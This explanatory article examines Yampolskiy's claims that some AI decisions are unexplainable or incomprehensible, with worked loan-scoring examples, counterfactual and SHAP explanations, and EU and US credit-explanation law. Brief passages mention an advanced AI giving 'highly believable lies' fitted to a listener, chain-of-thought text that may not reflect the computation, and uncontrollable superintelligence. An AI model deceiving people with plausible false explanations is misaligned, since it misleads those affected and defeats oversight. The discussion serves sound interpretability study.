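# Unexplainability and incomprehensibility of AI decisions

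## Why are AI decisions hard to explain at all?

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are two proposed limits on how well people can understand the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In this literature, a decision is any output a system produces for an input, such as a loan refusal, a chess move or a written answer. Unexplainability is the claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

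A programmer can inspect every step an AI system takes, but its decisions are still hard to explain or understand because of how people now make these systems. For decades, programmers wrote the rules themselves. Now they mostly write a training procedure, which produces the system's behaviour.

### Rules that people wrote

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team got from medical experts. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, then the conclusion is that it is *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8 out of 1.

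Explaining a decision in a rule-based system like MYCIN can be as easy as printing the rule, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1984) pointed out in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. They had restricted the rules to combinations of 60 basic building blocks so that a program could translate any rule into English, and MYCIN logged which rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. A doctor could therefore interrupt a session to request an explanation. In one sample session, the program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism (Gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen), then shows the rule that needs the missing fact. The doctor can type HOW to see the grounds for any item on that list. For the Gram stain, the answer is "You said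 so", with the number of the question where the doctor had entered it.

Even MYCIN's explanations were less complete than its team expected. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and soon got stuck on a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. He knew what all the words meant, he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline discolours developing teeth, but the program had no record of this. When he later tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, he found more gaps of this kind, which he described in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982). For example, MYCIN checked whether the patient had meningitis before it checked whether the infection was bacterial. A rule's author had chosen that order for a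 reason, but the rules didn't contain the reason, so MYCIN's explanations couldn't include it.

A readable program can still leave a lot unexplained, but a doctor could at least follow how MYCIN got from the facts to its advice, because a person had written each step as a meaningful statement.

### Weights that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. It contains no sentences that could be printed to explain a decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers supply examples instead of hand-written instructions, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance whenever it makes a mistake.

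An invented network, far smaller than any in use, shows the arithmetic. It scores loan applications from two numbers, income and debt, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8. Two neurons sit between the input and the output, and each multiplies the two inputs by its own weights and adds up the results:

- Neuron A has weights 2 and −1, so it computes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.
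- Neuron B has weights −1 and 3, so it computes −1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.9.

(A neuron whose sum falls below zero passes on zero. Without some kink like this, many layers could compute only what a single weighted sum can.) The output neuron then takes a weighted sum of these two results, using weights 4 and −1: 4 × 0.2 − 1 × 1.9 = −1.1. The bank approves scores above zero, so it refuses this applicant.

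Large systems use the same mechanism, differing mainly in scale and in how they connect their neurons. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers, and the last layer produces a score for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of passes through billions of weights.

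The developer can print out every weight and replay every multiplication. People still call such a system a black box, meaning that they can see what goes in and what comes out without understanding what happens in between. It is hard to understand because no single weight means much on its own. Nobody chose the 3 in neuron B because of some belief about debt; training left it there because it reduced the errors. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web "that no human can easily decipher". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same point in April 2025 by comparing AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. When a generative AI system summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses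 one word over another.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, offers a fair comparison because it has evaluated positions with both a hand-written formula and a neural network. The program searches through possible moves and needs a number for how good each resulting position is. For years, that number came from a formula based on experts' chess concepts. In August 2020, the developers added a neural network trained on millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. In one test of 60,000 games, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The developers kept both methods for a while, then removed the hand-written one in Stockfish 16.1. A player who wonders why the program rates a position highly can still follow the search move by move, but the number at the end of each line now comes from a network instead of a list of chess reasons.

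### Four things people call an explanation

A lot of disagreement about whether AI is explainable comes from people answering different versions of the question "Why did it do that?" There are at least four versions, and each has a separate answer for the refused loan.

One kind of explanation describes how the system computed the output. For the loan, that is all the arithmetic above. MYCIN was good at this kind of explanation, but it's where large networks are weakest, since the full answer is a list of billions of multiplications. Many current systems also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. That text looks like an account of the computation, but the computation in the weights produces both the text and the answer.

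An explanation may also need to show why the output is correct. The loan arithmetic doesn't show whether the applicant would have failed to repay. Clancey had the same difficulty with the tetracycline rule, because he could see exactly what it did but had no idea whether it was good medicine. A model can also reach a correct output by an unsound method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) mentions image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The label "fish" is correct, but anyone who learned how the model arrived at it would stop trusting the model on fish in the sea.

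People may also want to know which inputs mattered. In the loan network, the applicant's debt pushed the score down by 5.6 and the income pushed it up by 4.5, for a total of −1.1. These figures depend on the choice of comparison, which here is an applicant with no income and no debt. If the comparison is instead a typical applicant with the same income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, the income contributes nothing and the debt accounts for the entire difference. Both results are correct. For larger networks, researchers use methods such as LIME, which varies the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output, and SHAP, which divides credit among the inputs using a formula from game theory. These are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them afterwards for a model that was not designed to be understood.

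The last kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result. The loan applicant would have got the money with a debt of 0.64 instead of 0.8. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and it's probably the most useful of the four for a rejected applicant. But it can be exactly true while revealing almost nothing about the computation. There can also be more than one. An income of 0.63 with the same debt would also have got the applicant the loan, so somebody has to choose which explanation to give.

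An answer to one of these questions is often a poor answer to another. For example, a bank that can reliably tell applicants what would have changed the result may still not know how its model works.

### One decision or the whole model

All four answers above are local explanations, because each explains one decision about a single applicant. A global explanation covers how the model behaves over every input it might get. Sharkey and colleagues describe the local question as why a model made a particular decision, and the global question as how it solved a general class of problems. MYCIN could give both kinds of explanation to a limited extent, since a doctor could ask about the current case or ask how the program decides in general that an organism might be streptococcus.

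A bit of algebra shows that the loan network approves exactly those applicants whose income figure is more than seven-ninths of their debt figure. This rule is a complete global explanation of who gets a loan, and it doesn't mention the six weights or the two neurons. Everyone would like to have such an explanation for a large network. The algebra worked here because six weights are few enough to do by hand, and because the network happened to compute something simple. With billions of weights, nobody knows how to do the equivalent algebra, and nobody can assume that a short rule exists.

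Local explanations are much easier to get than global ones, which is partly why there are so many of them. But they don't combine into a global explanation. You can know that a model rejected one application because of debt without knowing whether a higher income could have changed the decision, or how the model treats very different applicants.

### The fields that work on it, and who is asking

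Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to the people who use them. Much of its history involves a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, its software toolkit. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, the company Charles River Analytics, worked on a tool to describe what a learning system did, how particular features of the data influenced the outcome, and how changing them would affect it. This description covers three of the four senses but leaves out whether the outcome was correct.

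In mechanistic interpretability, a more recent line of work, researchers try to find out what the parts inside a neural network compute. They break the network into simpler pieces, form a hypothesis about what each piece does and then test it. OpenAI's researchers say this approach has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's chain of thought, but could in principle give a more complete explanation.

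People want different things from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what counted against them and what they could change, which a page of weights wouldn't tell them. A professional who has to act on a system's advice needs reasons to accept or reject it. Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's recommendations to pursue. Engineers want to see the computation itself, or at least the part that went wrong, because they have to fix it. Regulators mostly need an explanation of the model's overall behavior. If they suspect a lender's model of discriminating, even a good explanation of one refusal won't settle the question, because the pattern only shows up across many applicants.

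Safety researchers probably need the most from explanations. OpenAI lists better oversight and early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour among the goals of interpretability, and Sharkey and colleagues want to predict how a model will act in situations it has never encountered. An explanation that leaves out minor factors can be good enough for an applicant, but it may omit the rare and dangerous behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

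Most research on explainable AI assumes that a good enough explanation exists and tries to find it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that one does not always exist. He presented unexplainability and incomprehensibility as complementary impossibility results, concerned mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. He counted hundreds of existing papers on explainable AI. Some discussed obstacles, such as the way complex models combine their inputs so that their effects are hard to separate, or the trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easily people can interpret it. But he wrote that these papers had treated the limits of explanation only implicitly, and that nobody had taken the trade-off to its logical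 conclusion.

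## What do unexplainability and incomprehensibility claim, and how do they fit together?

In 2019, Yampolskiy defined unexplainability as the "impossibility of providing an explanation for certain decisions made by an intelligent system" that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defined incomprehensibility as the "impossibility of completely understanding any 100%-accurate explanation" for certain decisions, "by any human". Most of the difficulty in these definitions comes from three phrases. "Certain decisions" is weaker than it looks, and "100% accurate" and "any human" are stronger than they look.

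### The wording of the definitions

"Certain decisions" means that some decisions lack a good explanation, without specifying how many. A bank that fully explains a loan refusal doesn't refute Yampolskiy, because he never claimed that all refusals are unexplainable. To refute him, someone would have to show that every decision of every system has a complete explanation people can understand. But the claim is of little help to someone faced with a particular decision, because the definitions don't provide a way to tell whether it is one of the unexplainable ones.

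He concentrated on a superintelligence "acting in novel and unrestricted domains", and he accepted that programs for simple games like tic-tac-toe are both explainable and comprehensible. He expected a spectrum in between. A year later Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, called a fixed tic-tac-toe program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". That's easy to accept because only 5,478 positions can come up in the game, and a short list of rules (win if you can, otherwise block, and so on) tells a player what to do in them. He classes such programs as narrow AI, meaning AI that does one kind of task, but they are explainable because the game is tiny. Stockfish is also narrow, since it only plays chess, yet its neural network is a black box.

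Yampolskiy counts an explanation as inaccurate if it omits anything that contributed to the decision, even if it gives the most important factors. So "100% accurate" means accurate and complete. He needs this stricter standard because most people would call an explanation accurate if everything in it is true, and by that standard every decision has an accurate explanation that is easy to follow. For the refused applicant in the invented loan network, one such explanation is "The network worked out a score from your application, and the score was below zero." Nearly all the difficulty of giving a 100% accurate explanation that people can understand comes from the requirement that it be complete.

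It's less clear what a complete explanation has to cover. The loan network's seven-ninths rule covers the result for every applicant but none of the steps that lead to it. Yampolskiy seems to want the steps as well, since he talks about features and weights. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask only for the results. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate how likely the system is to give each output, for any input and to any precision. They add that the same definition can cover the steps if the network's internal numbers are treated as part of its output.

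The phrase "any human" covers experts as well as the loan applicant, so a decision is not incomprehensible if one specialist can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of it. Yampolskiy wrote that some decisions of a superintelligence will never be explainable "even in principle", but that people will fail to understand "in practice". He granted that, with infinite time, people would in theory belong to the same class of computing machine as the AI. Someone who would need a million years to understand an explanation is a counterexample to the claim that understanding is impossible in principle, but not to the claim that it is impossible in practice.

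### Simplify, or report everything

Yampolskiy's main argument for unexplainability is a dilemma. A neural network's decision may depend on billions of factors. An explanation that simplifies them isn't 100% accurate because it leaves some out, as when a bank mentions only one or two of the hundred factors its model used. An explanation that reports all of them is "just a copy of trained DNN model" (a deep neural network, one with many layers), and nobody learns anything from it.

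A theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) supports the unexplainability claim by showing that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. The theorem measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs. But an explanation that was wrong about one case in a trillion would fail Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy and still be good enough for almost anybody.

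Suzuki and Wang's figures show that even a small model is too long for a person to read in a reasonable time, let alone remember. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters to a word, so someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion weights, which Suzuki and Wang regard as extremely small for 2026, contains 28 billion bits even at only 4 bits per weight. Reading it once would take seven years without sleep, or 21 years at eight hours a day. The record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits, and the model is about 120,000 times as long.

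After reading the model's weights, a person would still have to do the arithmetic. At one multiplication a second, a single pass through 7 billion weights would take about 220 years, and one answer can take hundreds of passes.

But a long explanation isn't always a hard one. Suzuki and Wang consider a string that repeats "01" a million times, and anyone can understand the one-line program that produces it. Similarly, a file of weights could be unreadable and still have a short equivalent, as the six weights of the loan network did. The dilemma leaves out this possibility. Yampolskiy tries to rule it out by appealing to data compression, where some data can't be made shorter without losing information. Suzuki and Wang prove that no short, completely faithful explanation exists if the system performs well in a complex enough environment. The seven years of reading, taken alone, only show that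 the weights are useless as an explanation, and a better one could still exist.

### One claim or two?

Suppose "comprehensible" means that at least one human could completely understand the explanation. Unexplainability then means that, for some decision, no explanation is both 100% accurate and completely understandable by a human. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decision, no human could completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate. These are the same statement, just as "no dog here is both big and quiet" is the same as "no big dog here is quiet". In symbols, let A(e) mean that e is a 100% accurate explanation of the decision, and H(e) that some human could completely understand e:

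$$\neg\exists e\,(A(e)\wedge H(e)) \iff \forall e\,(A(e)\rightarrow \neg H(e))$$

With this reading of "comprehensible", unexplainability and incomprehensibility are equivalent, so any argument for one is an argument for the other, and a counterexample to either refutes both.

Yampolskiy calls the two results complementary, so he presumably meant something else. In his abstract, he wrote that advanced AIs "would not be able to accurately explain some of their decisions", and that for the decisions they could explain, "people would not understand some of those explanations". On this reading, unexplainability is about decisions the AI can't accurately explain, and incomprehensibility is about other decisions, which it can explain but not in a way people understand.

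A complete explanation of a computer program's output always exists, made up of the code, the weights, the input and the arithmetic. So "not able to explain" has to mean that the system can't produce an explanation better than a copy of itself. Yampolskiy mentions systems that may not understand how they reach their own decisions, and compares them to people, who mostly can't explain how they recognise a face.

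The claims also differ if an explanation has to be comprehensible to the person asking. Yampolskiy writes that the usefulness of an explanation depends on who is trying to understand it. One of his examples is a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player can check every line, but a beginner gets lost. So the move is unexplainable to the beginner but not incomprehensible, since some human understands the explanation. If no human can understand an explanation, the beginner can't either, so on this reading incomprehensibility is the stronger claim.

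The queen sacrifice example has another problem. When Yampolskiy argues for unexplainability, he uses "explanation" to mean an account of how the system produced its decision. When he argues for incomprehensibility, his ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. The forced checkmate proves that the sacrifice was a good move, but it doesn't show how the program found it. Someone could completely understand the proof without understanding the program at all, so a reader can accept one of his claims and reject the other just by switching between the two meanings.

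The table below sorts examples by whether the person gets a 100% accurate explanation and whether people can understand what they get.

| | People understand it | People don't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation is 100% accurate** | A tic-tac-toe program's move, explained by its short list of rules | A language model's answer, explained by its code and published weights |
| **The explanation is incomplete or false** | A loan refusal, explained by two of a hundred factors | A chatbot's answer, explained by pages of jargon unrelated to how the chatbot computed it |

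Under the 2019 definitions, some decisions can never have an explanation that is both accurate and understandable. The abstract says that the AI would fail to explain some decisions accurately, and that people would fail to understand some of its accurate explanations. Inaccurate explanations that people can understand are probably the most dangerous, since people may not notice that anything is missing. Yampolskiy warned that an advanced AI could give "highly believable lies" fitted to what a particular person can understand.

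### The sender and the receiver

Yampolskiy also described the subject as a communication problem, in which the AI is a sender that encodes information in an explanation and the person is a receiver who has to decode it. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, deals with transmitting symbols, but an explanation also has to convey meaning. This fits the abstract's version of the two claims, with unexplainability as a failure of the sender and incomprehensibility as a failure of the receiver.

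*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge. In this model, an explanation can fail even if knowledge is complete, communication is perfect, and the explainer and listener want the same thing. An explainer who knows more may even find it harder to explain, possibly because there is more to search through.

A receiver can also lack the concepts needed to understand a message. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the concepts a machine uses with those a human interpreter understands, and calls the ones that only the machine has "alien concepts". A short explanation that relies on alien concepts could still mean nothing to the reader. Yampolskiy thinks that people are not smart enough to understand some concepts. The 2025 paper ends with an opposing conjecture, the Principle of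 Explanatory Optimism, and acknowledges that it gives no argument for it.

### Does accuracy always cost comprehensibility?

Yampolskiy calls explainability and comprehensibility a "conjugate pair", a term also used in quantum physics, where the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum is. Similarly, he argues, the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is. He concludes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable".

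This claim is much broader than either definition, because it covers every non-trivial explanation, while the definitions cover only certain decisions. It also doesn't fit his own example, since a forced checkmate in 12 moves is accurate, hardly trivial, and understandable to a good player. Sometimes accuracy even makes an explanation clearer. "Your income has to be more than seven-ninths of your debt" is more accurate than "you have too much debt", and more useful to an applicant. An explanation can also be neither accurate nor comprehensible, such as pages of irrelevant jargon.

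A weaker version is more plausible. Once somebody has found the clearest explanation that covers a given share of the factors, covering more of them will usually make it harder to follow. How much harder depends on the task. Suzuki and Wang describe a conflict between a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. If the right output is always a copy of the input, the best possible system has an explanation that is both complete and trivial. A bank could also avoid the conflict by switching to a simpler model that it can fully explain and accepting more mistakes, whereas there is no similar way to avoid the trade-off between position and momentum.

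### What Yampolskiy has said since

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy again called the two results complementary, telling Lucas Perry that "you cannot fully explain and the lower capability agent cannot fully understand". His 2019 definition referred to "any human", but here he was talking about any two agents with unequal abilities. He said people can do better with notes, computers and narrow AI tools, but significant differences would remain.

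Perry pressed Yampolskiy on partial explanations. Adults often compress their reasons into a sentence a child can understand, which loses information but still explains something. Yampolskiy replied that a lossy explanation isn't an accurate one. Perry then asked whether unexplainability was any different from lossy explanation. "If you take it to the extreme, I think they're going to converge," Yampolskiy said. If the two agents are nearly equal and the explanation skips only the last variable, the omission may not matter. Later in the interview, Yampolskiy said that a gap of five IQ points is "not a big deal". As the gap in ability grows, more of the decision goes unexplained, so a partial explanation gets closer to no explanation.

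This turns an all-or-nothing claim into a matter of degree, which is more useful because few people care whether an explanation covers 99.9% of the factors or all of them. But Yampolskiy didn't give much of an argument for the convergence. A large gap in ability doesn't guarantee that every decision has many important factors. A superintelligent doctor might refuse to prescribe a drug mainly because the patient is allergic to it, and the patient would understand that reason. It's also unclear how to measure what share of a decision an explanation covers.

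Perry also suggested that proofs about 100% certainty might not matter much if people could be very nearly certain. Yampolskiy answered that an almost perfectly safe system making a billion decisions a minute would still fail on its first day. That is a good reason to worry about tiny error rates in decisions, but it doesn't apply directly to explanations, because the share of factors an explanation leaves out isn't its error rate. An explanation that leaves out a thousandth of the factors may be right about every decision, or wrong in exactly the rare cases that matter.

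Yampolskiy's book *AI* (2024) covers the two results in one chapter. By September 2026 he was speaking more about current systems. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that real control of advanced AI would require people to explain how a system works, understand its internal processes and predict its specific actions. "We don't have that capability," he said, adding that understanding gets harder as models grow. This claim is about what people can do now. Even if it is completely right, the explanations may not be impossible, because researchers may just not have found them yet.

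### Three neighbouring claims

Yampolskiy has argued for several other limits that are easy to confuse with these two. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), unpredictability means people can't precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. Unverifiability is a limit on how certain anyone can be that a proof, a program or an AI's behaviour is correct. Uncontrollability means humanity can't stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

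Unpredictability is the closest of these to unexplainability, but either can occur without the other. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make, but a strong player could often explain a move afterwards. Anyone with a copy of a neural network and the same input can predict its output by running it, without understanding how it works.

Mario Brcic, who has surveyed impossibility results in AI with Yampolskiy, presents all five claims together in *Impossibility theorems in AI*. He also passes on a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who finds impossibility proofs useful but complains that they "often are not very careful about X", where X is the class of methods that a proof rules out. When a proof shows that no X can solve a problem, Lipton recommends looking carefully at methods outside X. For unexplainability, X is the class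 of 100% accurate explanations, so the obvious methods to examine are explanations that leave something out.

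## Is an explanation that gives only the main reasons false?

Most people who ask why a computer turned them down get one or two reasons. Yampolskiy gave the example of a mortgage system that considers a hundred facts about the applicant but explains its decision with only the top one or two. He objected that the other facts had contributed too, and that a decision based on the top two alone could have been different.

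### The loan example with numbers

Yampolskiy gave no figures, but it's easy to find some that bear him out. Suppose the system adds up 100 contributions and approves the loan if the total is zero or higher. One applicant's income contributes +1.0, and a missed payment contributes −0.8. The other 98 factors are minor things, such as the number of bank accounts, and each contributes −0.005. The total is

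$$1.0 - 0.8 - 98 \times 0.005 = -0.29$$

so the system refuses the loan. But the income and the missed payment alone add up to +0.2, which would be an approval. The missed payment counts 160 times as much as any one of the small factors, yet the 98 together turn a yes into a no.

If the bank says "we based our decision on your income and your missed payment", this is false, because the application would be approved if it were scored on those two factors alone. "Those were the two biggest factors" is true, but it doesn't explain the refusal.

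The bank could instead say, "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your loan." Taking away the −0.8 leaves +0.51, so this is exactly true. It's incomplete, since it mentions one factor out of a hundred. But it doesn't imply that the other 99 were irrelevant, because they all go into the +0.51 that would have led to approval.

So an explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be true. The bank's sentence fails Yampolskiy's standard only because it is incomplete.

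The bank's choice of which true sentence to give matters, because there are a great many. The applicant would also have got the loan if their income had contributed 1.29. Removing any 58 of the small factors would have brought the total to exactly zero, and there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose them. The missed payment is one reason for the refusal, and the small factors taken together are another. A neighbour with the same income and missed payment, but without the 98 small deductions, would have got the loan. If the two compared their cases, the applicant might well conclude that the bank had lied.

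### Counterfactual explanations

The sentence about the missed payment is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that companies give people such explanations after automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The statement assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same.

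Wachter and her co-authors adapted the idea from the philosophy of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that you know something only if you would stop believing it if it were false. Under Wachter's test, a fact explains someone's belief if the person wouldn't hold the belief without that fact. The explanation can be correct even if the belief is silly. If somebody trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, the star sign correctly explains the trust. In the same way, the bank's sentence correctly explains what the model did, even if missed payments turn out to be a poor guide to who repays.

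"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" says an explanation should help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change next time. It argues that none of these requires knowing how the system works inside.

An applicant who is told that a loan would have been approved without one missed payment can contest the refusal if the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. This explanation is less useful as advice, because nobody can go back and make a payment on time. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem and suggested giving several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. They also wanted the change to be as small as possible, but someone has to decide whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment, and they left that question open.

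An explanation that gives only the main reasons would leave out some grounds for complaint. Suppose one of the 98 small factors is a postcode that acts as a stand-in for ethnicity. Removing it would raise this applicant's total only from −0.29 to −0.285. The loan would still be refused, so no counterfactual about the postcode alone could explain this refusal. But an applicant with a total of −0.003 would be refused because of the postcode. A regulator would need a way to find such factors that doesn't rely on these explanations.

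### When factors interact

The arithmetic so far has been easy because the contributions add up. The missed payment subtracts 0.8 whatever else is in the application. But in a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others.

Suppose the 0.8 penalty applies to anyone who has missed a payment or moved house in the past year, and this applicant has done both. The total is still −0.29. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. The total rises to +0.51 only if both are removed.

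SHAP, the method that divides credit among the inputs, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have been added. Whichever of the two comes first lowers the total by 0.8 and the other changes nothing, so each gets −0.4. That's a reasonable way to divide the effect. But an applicant who read the missed payment's −0.4 as a forecast would expect a total of +0.11 without the missed payment, when the bank would still refuse.

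With 100 factors there are 4,950 pairs that might interact like this, and about 10³⁰ possible combinations of factors. This is a practical problem for SHAP because the computation needed for an exact result doubles with each factor added. Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, note that exact SHAP is therefore infeasible for language models, where every piece of text is a factor. They also criticize LIME because its ranking of the factors can change considerably when someone runs it again on the same input. According to a survey that Yampolskiy quotes, two equally accurate models can take different internal routes to the same answer, so a bank that retrained its model might give the same applicant different reasons.

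Interactions between factors are less of a problem for counterfactuals. To check whether the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, the bank can delete the missed payment and run the model again. The result is exact, however complex the network is. But interactions make it harder to find a useful change, because several factors may have to change at once, and to know whether the answer still holds if something else changes too.

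Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, overlook this difference when they argue against post-hoc explanation in general. They describe it as building a simpler model, or a list of important variables, to stand in for the original model. If the second model matched the original exactly, they argue, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. So for a real black box, the second model is either unfaithful or nobody knows whether it's faithful. This argument is close to Yampolskiy's dilemma, and it works well against LIME, which fits a second model. But a counterfactual is a fact about the original model and involves no second one.

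### People rarely ask for the whole cause

Yampolskiy's standard would also rule out almost every explanation that people give each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. He pointed out that physical causes go back to the Big Bang, but most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops.

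According to Miller, people select one or two causes with a contrast in mind. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and the user asks why it didn't choose beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but the number of legs is enough to answer the question. If the user asks why the program didn't choose octopus, which also has eight legs, the answer is that it only classifies arthropods. Neither answer would work for the other question.

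Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened without them. In a study Miller describes, researchers tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide. When participants had to judge what the collision had caused, their eyes followed the path one of the balls would have taken without the collision.

According to *Explainable AI* (2017), the philosopher Peter Lipton concluded from this in 1990 that a contrastive question can have a complete answer even if nobody knows all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. Suppose our applicant asks why a colleague got the loan with an application that was identical except that it had no missed payment. "The missed payment" is a complete answer. If the applicant asks instead about the neighbour who had also missed a payment, the complete answer is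 the 98 small factors. Yampolskiy's question has no foil. He asks for everything that went into the decision, and the complete answer to that is enormous.

For a yes-or-no decision like a loan, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nearly the same. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that they differ when there are more than two possible outcomes. If a program recommends treatment A, a contrastive explanation tells the doctor why it recommended A rather than B, whereas a counterfactual one shows how small changes to the patient's data would have changed the recommendation. The paper argues that the best alternative to compare against is the one the person would have chosen, since that is where their reasoning differs from the program's.

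Miller's survey is good evidence about what people ask for, but it doesn't show that the explanations they get are safe to rely on. He says that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. Someone can also be satisfied with an explanation that leaves out what they most needed to know. Miller stresses that explanation is a conversation in which the listener can keep asking questions, which most AI tools don't allow. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explanation systems by the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who found that letting users interact with the explanation helped their understanding most but was the least used approach.

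### What the law requires

The main European and American rules require less than a complete explanation. If they required complete ones, companies could hardly use neural networks for credit decisions.

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The German privacy site datenschutz-notizen quotes the central passage, which requires a concise and intelligible account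 of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" rules out a plausible story that has nothing to do with the calculation.

The credit firm has to explain its method but doesn't have to give the customer its algorithm. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the firm can't refuse to answer just because it wants to protect trade secrets. An authority or court can see the information and weigh the two sides' interests. The judges didn't regard a complex formula as an adequate explanation, because it isn't intelligible. One of their suggestions was to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, much as Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

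That ruling is still the interpretation of the current GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". That is close to a legal definition of giving only the main reasons. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, notes. Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision using the AI's output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully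 involved.

The start date of the right in Article 86 is somewhat unclear. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But an amendment published a few days earlier, the AI Omnibus, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right formally exists already, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet. A refused applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

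The United States has had a rule like this for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses credit must give specific reasons on request, and Regulation B, which implements the act, asks for the principal ones. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Regulation B therefore accepts incomplete explanations, though it doesn't let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score, which is true but useless to the applicant.

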